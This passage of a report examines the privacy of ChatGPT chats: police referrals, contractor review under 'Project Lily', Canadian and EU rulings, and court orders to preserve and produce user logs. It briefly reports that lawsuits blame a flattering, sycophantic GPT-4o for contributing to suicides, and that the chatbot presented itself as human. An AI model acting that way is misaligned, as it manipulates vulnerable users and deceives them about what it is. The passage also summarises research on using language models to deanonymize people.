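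The share of correct referrals depends heavily on how many users are planning violence, which nobody knows. If the number were 9,000 instead of 900, about 45% of referrals would be correct. Some users who are flagged incorrectly may still be causing harm. For example, someone who describes hurting a former partner, with no real plan to do it, may be frightening that person in other ways.

Most of the privacy loss happens before any referral. In the original example, reviewers read the conversations of 900,000 people who were planning nothing, some of whom had written about abuse, nightmares or a crime novel. If each review took ten minutes, the work would occupy only about 80 full-time staff, so cost would not stop a company from doing it.

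At its actual third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make roughly 800 referrals a year, compared with more than 9,700 in the example. It may be far better than the example's reviewers at rejecting wrong flags, or it may miss many more dangerous people. It is impossible to tell which from the total without also knowing how many referrals led police to a real plan.

### The case for telling the police

For the families, a missed referral, which can lead to eight deaths, is far worse than a mistaken one, which may put an innocent person through a frightening visit from the police. On that view, referrals would be worth making even if only one in thirteen were correct. The police already look into many reports that come to nothing, and they can check things a chatbot company cannot, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether a teacher is also worried.

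The arithmetic also describes an average flag, and the June account was probably not average. The classifier had flagged it, and it had gone to people who, according to the plaintiffs, thought it credible. OpenAI's later statements support the families on this point. The company says it would refer the account to the police today, and Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" it had not alerted them.

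Banning a dangerous user without a referral is in some ways the worst of the available choices, because the user learns that someone has noticed while nobody who could help or stop them is informed. The ban also led Van Rootselaar to use a second account, which OpenAI did not connect with the first.

A referral might not have prevented the killings. In June 2025 the police might have heard about a chatbot conversation that mentioned a mall, visited an unhappy teenager and found no grounds to do more. But they would have had the chance to investigate, which is most of what the families are asking for.

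### What a police visit can do

Part of the case against telling the police is that an encounter with officers can be fatal for someone who is mentally ill. In its 2018 *Deadly Force* investigation, CBC News examined more than 460 fatal encounters with Canadian police since 2000 and found that about 70% of the people who died had mental health or substance abuse problems. In the United States, about one in five people in The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings had shown signs of mental illness. In 2020, an officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check.

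These figures count deaths, so they don't measure the risk of any one visit, which is probably small. But they show that people in a mental health crisis bear much of that risk. A referral from a chatbot company may add to the danger, because the officers arrive expecting someone violent and may know nothing else about the person.

Some calls can go to health workers instead of the police. Dee and Pyne (2022), in *A Community Response Approach to Mental Health and Substance Abuse Crises Reduced Crime*, studied a Denver programme that sent a mental health clinician and a paramedic. Reports of the minor crimes it targeted fell by 34% in the areas it served, and violent crime did not detectably rise. The programme did not handle calls about serious violence, so it is not a model for responding to a credible threat to a school. But it would suit a user who seems confused and frightened, or suicidal,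 much better than an armed officer would. This evidence supports OpenAI's decision not to refer adults' self-harm to the police.

The harm can also go beyond a police visit. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police arrested after OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to the Brazilian authorities. The police accused him of talking with ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

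OpenAI links to a report of this case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The referral may have saved a child's life, but it may also have put a man in jail for things he would never have done. The chatbot's missing replies matter either way, because a violent sentence written in answer to a chatbot's suggestion can mean something different from one where the user raised the subject. The chatbot's replies are a central part of the evidence in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. A company that makes a referral should send both sides of the relevant conversation, even if its own product looks bad as a result.

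Some people have violent thoughts that do little to predict what they will do. In one form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, people have unwanted thoughts of harming someone they love, often a child, and are horrified by them. They need to describe those thoughts to get help. If they expect a chatbot to report them, they will probably stop asking, and OpenAI's new power to end chats about violence could have the same effect even if the police are never involved. Nobody has measured how many people this deters, and it would be hard to measure because the company has no record of conversations that never took place.

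The consequences of a referral also depend on the country, since police might respond with a careful visit or a beating. OpenAI does not say whether there are police forces it will not contact. Users can appeal against a ban, but they cannot withdraw a report once the police have it. They may never learn about it unless a law such as PIPEDA requires the company to tell them.

The case for referral is strongest when trained reviewers have read the conversation and find the threat to other people credible. It weakens quickly as the rule expands to vaguer signs of anger or distress, because wrong referrals become more common and more of them involve people who are ill. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could show where the company's own rule falls between these cases if it gave the share of referrals in which police found a real plan and the number in which someone was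 hurt. Rijo notes that the company has not said which figures it will publish.

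## Project Lily: contractors reading chats to improve ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations because an automated system had flagged her account. The company also pays people to read chats by users it does not suspect of anything. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the technology news site 404 Media on 14 September, that hundreds of contractors were rating ChatGPT's answers to real people. Their work improves ChatGPT, and some of it should make the chatbot safer for vulnerable users, but it also lets strangers read what those users wrote.

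### What the contractors see

Contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, and may see a whole conversation. They do not see usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see the chats, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

Reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The summary appears above the prompt and can reveal the user's likely location and some earlier requests. A contractor who opened the question about sleeping tablets might therefore learn that the woman had also asked about divorce. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, but warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it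 has limited context.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company replied only after publication, pointing to a help page. A notice shown to new users would have been a better answer. Four Canadian privacy regulators, including the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, reproduced it in a joint report of May 2026: "Chats may be reviewed and used to train our models." Another version mentioned review "by our AI trainers". OpenAI had not hidden the practice, but account holders saw the notice only once, and many people could take "reviewed" to mean reviewed by software. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

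Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that it does this for users who turn on a setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. King and colleagues counted Anthropic among the companies that train on consumer chats by default, so some of those users may have accepted a setting that was already on.

404 Media saw real user prompts as well as internal documents. The leak that informed the public about Project Lily therefore also exposed some users' chats to people outside the review programme.

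### How a rating changes the chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word by training on a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. Users' chats are used later, in fine-tuning, which makes the answers more useful and less harmful. According to the Canadian regulators, human trainers for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate. The trainers also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and training adjusted the model to favour answers like those they preferred. Developers call this ranking method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

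Suppose a contractor receives the question about the second sleeping tablet with three possible answers. One tells the woman not to worry, another refuses to discuss medication, and the third asks what she took and gives her the number of a poison centre. If the contractor ranks the third answer highest, ChatGPT becomes more likely to respond that way to other people. The contractor doesn't need to know her name, but her age, the dose and her other medicines may all affect which answer is safe, and she might not want a stranger to read those details.

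Internal documents seen by 404 Media show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them) and to stop presenting itself as human. Cox notes that plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame the flattery of an older model, GPT-4o, for contributing to suicides. A chatbot that praises someone's delusions, or tells a lonely teenager that it loves them, can do serious harm without producing anything a violence classifier would flag. Users' ratings are a poor safeguard because people who enjoy flattery will probably give it a thumbs-up, whereas a contractor with written instructions can mark it down.

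This is a good reason to have people examine intimate conversations, but a weaker reason to use conversations from people who have not clearly agreed. OpenAI already employs trainers who write conversations, and it tested its privacy filter on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts. Artificial chats could probably cover many requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas, but they may be worse at reproducing how a chatbot's flattery of an isolated person builds up over weeks. OpenAI could ask volunteers for such conversations, although the people in most distress might be the least likely to volunteer.

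### How this differs from abuse review

Both kinds of review involve a person reading a private chat, but OpenAI chooses the chats for different reasons and gives users different choices.

| | Review to improve the model | Abuse review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Better answers, including less flattery | Enforcing the rules and preventing harm |
| Selection | A subset of users' chats, with no suspicion needed | Usually a classifier's flag |
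| Readers | Contractors and employees who train the model | Trained safety reviewers, with experts for difficult cases |
| Link to the user | No username, but sometimes a memory summary | Reviewers can consider the account's earlier behaviour |
| Possible result | A change to the model | A ban or a referral |
| Opt-out | Turn off training or use a temporary chat | None |

Turning off training therefore does not stop an abuse reviewer from reading a flagged chat.

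OpenAI has to be able to trace a flagged chat to an account to ban the user. Contractors do not need that link to compare two answers, so OpenAI can remove it before they see the chat. This protects the user, but if a contractor came across a suicide plan that the classifiers had missed, OpenAI could try to help only if it had kept some way to find the account. Keeping one would also make the chat easier to trace for anyone else who gained access to it.

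### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose the memory summary places a user in a town of 20,000 people, and her chat shows that she is a woman in her forties who teaches at a secondary school and has twins. About 10,000 residents are women, and perhaps 1,400 of them are in their forties. If 1 in 50 of those teaches at a secondary school, 28 remain. If 1 in 60 of those has twins, she is probably the only person who fits. A neighbour could recognise her even though the chat contains no name, address or telephone number.

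A filter that looks for names and numbers will leave most of this description in place. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI used an outside company's filter that removed certain identifiers but not opinions or personal characteristics. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia and its fellow regulators noted that the remaining text could reveal someone's ethnicity, sexual orientation or health.

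OpenAI has since replaced that filter with its own, which it says uses context to recognise private information. It told the regulators that the new tool found 98% to 99% of the personal information in a public test set of about 300,000 artificial text samples, and wrongly marked 3% to 6% of harmless text. OpenAI had first trained the tool on a small part of that set, which probably raised its score. On the artificial chats, the tool found 25% more identifiers than the old filter and made 96% fewer false detections.

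Even a very good filter will sometimes miss something in a long conversation. If a chat contains 20 identifying details and the filter has an independent 99% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If it has a 98% chance of catching each one, that rises to about 33%. A contractor who reads a few dozen such chats would probably see several that still contain a name, an address or something similar. The test score also covers only details that someone labelled as personal information. A tool could find all of these and still leave in the combination of teacher, town and twins, which could identify someone.

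Language models have made it much cheaper to exploit what remains. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as location, age, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the human annotators' answers about 85% of the time. The study shows how a model can collect small clues that writers never meant as descriptions of themselves, although it did not identify anyone by name.

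Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) went further in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. In one experiment, they matched users of the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. A language model extracted clues about each person, a search program found profiles with similar clues, and a model compared the best candidates and decided whether any matched. Across their experiments, the method found up to 68% of the correct matches when it was set cautiously enough that 90% of its answers were right. The best older method found almost none. The researchers checked the answers using people who had linked their own accounts, and these people may be easier to find than those trying to stay anonymous.

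The closest test to a chatbot conversation used interviews that Anthropic's AI had conducted and the company had published without names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used commercially available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, which in some cases was enough to identify the person. Scientists are unusually exposed because they publish their work under their names. A patient with no public profile would be harder to find through a web search, but a relative or colleague who read the chat might still recognize them.

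These experiments weaken the argument that people cannot be identified once their usernames are removed. They do not show that any contractor has identified a ChatGPT user. Most contractors presumably have no interest in doing so, and a company can restrict copying and log what they open. The findings also apply to de-identified chats that a company hands over in a lawsuit, whose recipients may have more time and better tools.

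### What the Canadian regulators decided

The Canadian investigation began before Project Lily became public. In April 2023 the federal regulator took up a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. The regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined a month later. Their report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. The investigators interviewed employees and tested ChatGPT, but OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, so they relied heavily on the company's account of how it filtered and separated chats.

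All four regulators accepted that using chats to train the models was proportionate. They reasoned that some use of real conversations was necessary to improve the answers, and that OpenAI had reduced the risk to users. It took only a small subset of chats, separated them from accounts, filtered out some identifiers and told its trainers to exclude personal information. Account holders could also opt out. By contrast, the regulators found OpenAI's collection of personal information from websites excessive.

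A use of personal information can be proportionate and still lack valid consent. OpenAI argued that users had given implied consent by choosing to type personal information into ChatGPT when notices and policies were available to them. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators disagreed. Under their laws, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive or if people would not reasonably expect the use. The regulators found that the chats could contain sensitive information despite the filter, and that many early users probably did not understand what training involved, "including the potential review of their conversations by human trainers".

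OpenAI pointed out that by October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. The three regulators did not accept this as approval, since people who don't know about a practice will not look for a way to stop it. Until April 2024, users who opted out through their account settings also lost their chat history, which the regulators called a deceptive design. Google's Keep Activity setting still ties opting out to losing chat history. For a time, people who used ChatGPT in a phone's browser without signing in could not find the opt-out. OpenAI did not fix this until November 2025.

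Quebec's law requires companies to inform people when collecting data directly from them for a purpose like this one. The federal office's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that Quebec's regulator found the notice adequate for people with an account or the mobile app, but not for those using the free website without an account, who saw it only after sending their first prompt. The regulator also found that OpenAI should have left training off by default. This would probably have greatly reduced the number of chats OpenAI could use, because most people leave such settings as they are.

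| Regulator | Finding on the use of chats | Overall outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Express consent needed for the old models; implied consent acceptable for newer ones | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Express consent needed for the old models; no finding on newer ones | Unresolved, because of data taken from websites |
| Quebec | Better notice needed for people without accounts; training should be off by default | Consent and retention unresolved; purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved; no finding on openness or accuracy |

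"Conditionally resolved" means the federal regulator upheld the complaint but accepted OpenAI's changes and promises as a remedy. The federal office's *Backgrounder* lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, although it also mentions the province's recommendations on retention. The provinces can issue binding orders, while the federal regulator can only make recommendations.

The federal regulator now accepts implied consent partly because OpenAI has a better filter. It also reasons that people have become more familiar with AI, so they may reasonably expect companies to train models on some of their chats. A practice can thus become acceptable in law because companies have carried it on for long enough. The reasoning is also incomplete, because a person may know that ChatGPT learns from conversations without knowing that a contractor might read hers. The three regulators had treated human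 reading as part of what early users did not understand, but the federal regulator's later conclusion refers only to a basic understanding of training. Cox's source is only one person, but their comment suggests that users' lack of understanding about human reading remained a problem four months later.

### How long OpenAI keeps training chats

The Canadian report also gives a retention period that Christakis could not find in OpenAI's public policies. OpenAI told the regulators that it filters conversations used for training, separates them from users' accounts, and stores them for up to three years. It said it deletes conversations within 30 days if a user closes their account or turns off their chat history, with exceptions for fraud prevention and legal duties. A training copy could therefore last much longer than the original. Separating the copy from the account protects the user's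 identity, but it could also make it difficult for OpenAI to find the copy if the user later wanted it deleted.

Keeping data for three years may help developers compare new models with old ones or find out why a model gives bad answers. But OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without completing a formal retention policy for personal information, and had no schedule for deleting the raw text it collected from websites. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts found OpenAI's retention procedures inadequate. OpenAI has since adopted a deletion policy and set retention periods for different kinds of user data.

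It also made several promises with deadlines:

- When the report appeared in May, OpenAI was to publish a blog post for Canadians explaining that it may review chats and train on them, and to promote it in the Canadian media.
- By early August, people using the website without an account were to see the same warning before their first prompt, with advice not to share sensitive information.
- By early November, OpenAI was to provide clearer exports of users' data and report on its safeguards for retired datasets that it keeps only for scientific comparison.

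OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met all its commitments. None of those commitments requires it to ask users before a contractor reads their chats, tell them afterwards or reduce the number of contractors. The advice not to share sensitive information is also of limited use to someone who uses ChatGPT because of an illness. She can leave out her name, but ChatGPT cannot answer her question unless she mentions the illness.

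### The duty to inform in Europe

In Europe, OpenAI is not excused from telling users about the contractors just because the contractors do not know who the users are. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this issue in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. An EU body that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, without having told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive them.

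The court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them, not on whether the recipient can. Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily, reasoning that OpenAI knows whose account a chat comes from when it collects it, so it has to tell the user about the recipients even if a contractor in North America could never work out who wrote the chat.

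The case arose under a separate data protection law for EU institutions, but that law's rules on this point closely resemble the GDPR's. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients, so a clear statement from OpenAI that contractors read some chats could still be enough. The ruling concerns the duty to inform, so it does not decide whether OpenAI has a valid legal ground for the review, or whether the review satisfies Article 9 when a chat mentions someone's health.

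Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI over the training itself, fining it €15 million in December 2024. Of that, €9 million was for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis. The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian television, radio and other media. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, so the fine is weak evidence that European law forbids training on chats.

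Project Lily soon led to a lawsuit in the United States. Two users have filed a proposed class action over third parties reviewing chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Another proposed class action, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, concerns children's data. These are allegations, and neither filing establishes that OpenAI broke the law.

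### What this means for abuse monitoring

The Canadian findings on chats concern training. Like the Italian decision and the EU ruling, they leave open whether OpenAI may scan conversations for misuse, how long it may keep flagged ones, and when its staff may read them. Any conclusion about abuse monitoring is an inference, and the Canadian reasoning supports inferences both for and against it.

The three regulators' argument about expectations applies quite well to safety review too. A person who does not expect a contractor to rate her chat may be just as surprised that a safety reviewer reads it. A single notice during sign-up does little to prepare her for either. Health information is also just as sensitive when a reviewer reads it to check for danger as when a contractor reads it to improve an answer.

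The regulators' argument about choice is harder to apply to monitoring for misuse. They held that OpenAI must let users refuse training because it can provide ChatGPT without training on their chats. OpenAI could reply that it cannot provide the service safely without looking for misuse. That would be a reasonable defence of monitoring in general, but it would not by itself justify reading every flagged chat or keeping it for years.

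The finding that training was proportionate helps a company defend abuse review even less. It depended on measures such as separating chats from accounts and letting users opt out, which abuse review cannot fully adopt. A regulator would have to judge whether preventing violence or fraud justifies the greater intrusion, using evidence about how often the reviews find real danger. British Columbia's privacy commissioner may be able to do this in the Tumbler Ridge investigation, if OpenAI has to produce the records it is contesting in court.

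## The New York Times lawsuit and the 20 million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT. Other newspapers and many authors brought similar cases, and one federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. The cases aren't about users' privacy, but the plaintiffs wanted users' conversations as evidence of what ChatGPT does with their work. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats, and later to hand over 20 million chats. The orders covered different chats.

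| | Preservation order | Production order |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 May 2025 | 7 November 2025 |
| Chats covered | Those OpenAI would otherwise have deleted | A sample of 20 million that OpenAI had kept |
| OpenAI's duty | Store them separately | Give de-identified copies to the plaintiffs |
| Who could read them | A small legal and security team at OpenAI | The plaintiffs' lawyers and consultants |
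| Result of OpenAI's challenge | Upheld on 26 June 2025 | Kept in December 2025, affirmed on 5 January 2026 |
| What followed | Ended for new chats on 26 September 2025 | OpenAI complied |

### The order to keep deleted chats

In American litigation, a party must keep relevant evidence as soon as it expects a lawsuit, even without a court order. This duty is called a legal hold. In January 2025 the court learned that OpenAI was still deleting chat logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not told her whether it would. In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate" all the logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required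 it.

She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Suppose users delete one chat in twenty, and copied news articles appear five times as often in deleted chats as in the rest. A study that left out the deleted chats would then miss about a fifth of all the copying.

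Wang put off deciding whether the order was proportionate because she thought it was too early to decide without more information, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. There is good reason to preserve the chats first, since a court can let a company delete them later but cannot bring them back once they are deleted. But this approach burdened people who had deliberately deleted their chats.

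The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* notes that it also covered temporary chats. Enterprise and education customers were exempt.

Two users tried to intervene. Wang turned down the first because he had filed on behalf of his company without a lawyer. The second, Aidan Hunt, argued that the order created a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang refused his request too, answering that the order only required a private company to keep data for a lawsuit. She was right that this is not surveillance, but Hunt also made the simpler complaint that he had learned from an online forum that OpenAI was keeping his deleted chats. With no users in the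 case, only OpenAI argued for their privacy, and it had its own reasons to withhold the logs from the plaintiffs.

District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, upheld the order at a hearing on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*. The two sides later agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume ordinary deletion from 26 September but required it to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites, most of which appear to be small news sites.

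If the woman with the sleeping tablets had deleted her chat in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep it past the usual 30 days. Since the agreement, OpenAI can delete that chat if she wrote from Dublin, but not if she wrote from Chicago. The agreement sets no date for deleting the chats OpenAI must still keep.

### How the plaintiffs came to ask for 20 million chats

The newspapers first asked in May 2024 for chat logs "related to" their articles. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for them. It compresses old conversations for storage, so it would have to decompress billions of them to find every chat that mentioned The New York Times. The two sides settled on a sample instead. According to OpenAI's (2025) objection to the production order, the newspapers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. They then asked for 120 million and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20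 million.

The newspapers needed a large sample because they were looking for something rare. Their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant output, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in 20 million. A sample of 200,000 would have contained only 2 to 12, too few for a reliable estimate.

In October 2025, while it was still removing identifying details from the sample, OpenAI offered to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only the relevant ones. One of its methods was n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a chat shares with an article. The newspapers demanded the whole sample and accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, which OpenAI denies making.

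### Why the judges ordered all of them

Wang's two-page *Order* of 7 November granted the newspapers' request. She found that OpenAI had failed to explain why it was not enough to remove identifying details and rely on the protective order, which restricts how the parties may use evidence. The only precedent she cited was a case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a sample of five million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily, so the judge there never had to decide whether to exclude irrelevant chats. That is a good answer, and the order would have been weak if it had rested on the precedent alone.

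Wang gave a stronger reason in December, when she refused to reconsider. She held that chats unrelated to the newspapers' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. OpenAI argues that its copying is fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the old one. If OpenAI says that people mostly use ChatGPT for things newspapers don't offer, the newspapers can fairly ask to see what people use it for. A search for copied sentences would miss a chat that summarised the morning's news in new words and saved the user a visit to the Times.

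This explains why OpenAI's best-known argument failed. OpenAI said that more than 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant, but it counted a chat as relevant only if it contained the newspapers' material. The newspapers put the relevant share at 14% to 24%, the range that Chatterji and colleagues found for conversations seeking information. That estimate was too high because, as OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter to Wang, it would include someone asking how to poach an egg.

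Wang counted the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million as a third privacy safeguard, in addition to her two earlier ones. If OpenAI held 40 billion logs and the sample were random, any given chat would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being included. But someone with 1,000 chats would have about a 39% chance that at least one was included. The reduction would therefore give much less protection to people who use ChatGPT every day to manage an illness or loneliness than to occasional users.

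Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He could have overturned the magistrate judge's rulings only if they were one or the other. OpenAI had argued that she should have adopted its search proposal because it exposed fewer people. Stein replied that no legal authority required her to choose the least burdensome method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's proposal.

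OpenAI had relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 case in which an appeals court held that a judge should have limited disclosure of wiretapped phone calls to the relevant ones. Stein found that case different because the calls had been recorded secretly, and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" (quoted in National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026).

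Voluntary conversations do differ from wiretapped ones, but that difference only weakly supports the decision. Patients speak voluntarily to their doctors, and few people would say that this makes a later disclosure to strangers harmless. The appeals court had also written that the government had no right to irrelevant conversations even if the wiretaps were lawful. The finding that the unrelated chats were relevant after all is a better basis for Stein's decision.

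The newspapers could have learned how people use ChatGPT without their lawyers having access to every chat. A neutral expert could have run a classifier approved by both sides over the 20 million logs and reported only the totals, much as OpenAI did in its own study of ChatGPT use. OpenAI's proposal was less attractive to the newspapers because it left OpenAI in charge of the search.

### What the newspapers' lawyers can learn about users

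Wang called OpenAI's removal of identifying details "exhaustive". OpenAI told her that the process was not designed to remove medical details, financial information or other private information that does not directly identify someone. It also reminded the court that AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names in 2006, and that two Times reporters identified one of them. More recent re-identification experiments support OpenAI's point that removing names may not keep people anonymous. OpenAI has been less worried about this weakness elsewhere, since its contractors read chats that have been through a similar kind of filter.

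The Times also took privacy more seriously when the logs were its own. It had resisted handing over 82,150 records of its AI use and invoked the reporter's privilege, which protects journalists' confidential work.

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with the order. The company describes a broader de-identification process, meant to mask "other private information" too, and controls to stop the Times copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the law professor Matthew Sag warned against over-dramatising the order, because it lets the plaintiffs analyse conversations without making them public. That leaves these users less exposed than people whose chats become exhibits. But a woman who wrote about a miscarriage or an abusive husband might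 not want any lawyer to read her chats, and nobody has to tell her if one does.

### What has happened since January 2026

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). OpenAI had only recently discovered them, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs are more likely to contain copying because they date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles.

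Wang told the parties to agree on how to de-identify these logs in light of her earlier rulings. But the orders now covered 108 million logs, more than five times the earlier sample of 20 million, whose limited size had counted as a protection for users.

In January, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reported that the newspapers were also asking OpenAI to retrieve potentially millions of deleted chats, and wanted sanctions. In July they filed a motion accusing the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the newspapers were trying to invade the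 privacy of people not involved in the case.

The two sides agreed on a large sample because OpenAI said it could not search its logs. If the newspapers are right that OpenAI had tools to find the relevant chats in 2024, its privacy argument looks much weaker, and it would bear much of the blame for the exposure of the other chats.

In September, the parties asked Stein to rule without a trial. He had not yet decided the central question, whether training on the articles was fair use, when Hendrix (2026) reviewed the case on 11 November in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

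### Whether companies should keep less

National Law Review observes that the dispute was possible only because OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs. Critics of long retention argue that deleting chats protects users more reliably than any filter or protective order, because a court cannot order a company to hand over a chat that no longer exists. For example, neither order reached the data of ZDR customers.

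Deletion can also destroy evidence, including evidence against the company that deletes it. The families in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits need the shooter's chats to show how ChatGPT answered her. A company whose product had encouraged a suicide would benefit if the conversation were deleted after 30 days, and it could describe the deletion as respect for privacy.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. A company that routinely deletes chats after 30 days, before it has reason to expect a lawsuit about them, is not hiding anything. Once it expects a lawsuit, it should keep the relevant chats. But a large AI company is now almost always in court somewhere, so a duty to keep every chat until the litigation ends could leave users with no real right to delete theirs.

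Narrower holds would help. Wang might have needed only a random tenth of the deleted chats to learn whether they differed from the rest, and OpenAI could have erased the other nine tenths on schedule. Companies could also give users a digitally signed copy of each conversation. A family could then prove what a chatbot had said after the company's copy was gone, if they could open the device holding the signed copy.

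### Police warrants and other demands for chats

Police can also compel companies to hand over chats, usually one account at a time. In the United States, they can often get basic account details with a subpoena, but OpenAI's policy is to require a judge-approved warrant for the content of conversations. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators in Maine suspected a man of running websites that shared child abuse material. He had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, which were harmless, and the investigators asked OpenAI for data on the account he had used.

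OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The copyright case affected far more people, but police who obtain an account know whose it is and can use what they find to help send that person to prison.

Police can also use a warrant to identify everyone who typed certain words, rather than to get the records of a known suspect. After a fatal arson in Denver, they obtained a warrant for information on everyone who had searched Google for the address of the house. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023. Police could similarly ask a chatbot company to identify everyone who had asked about a lethal dose of a certain sleeping tablet. This might help them find a poisoner, but it would also give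 them the names of people who had made a mistake with their medicine or were thinking of suicide. The longer the company keeps chats, the more of these people police would identify.

OpenAI's figures leave out the many cases in which police find chats on a suspect's phone. They also provide little information about civil lawsuits, where one side can demand chats directly from the other. TechSpot cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and the true number is probably higher.

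One of those cases involved a teenager, named in court papers only as R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome. But a teenager considering a lawsuit over his mental health now has a reason not to tell a chatbot how he feels.

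### Privilege for conversations with an AI

Some conversations are privileged, meaning a court generally cannot force anyone to reveal them. In February 2026, two American judges considered whether people who use an AI to prepare for a case have similar protection, and reached different results.

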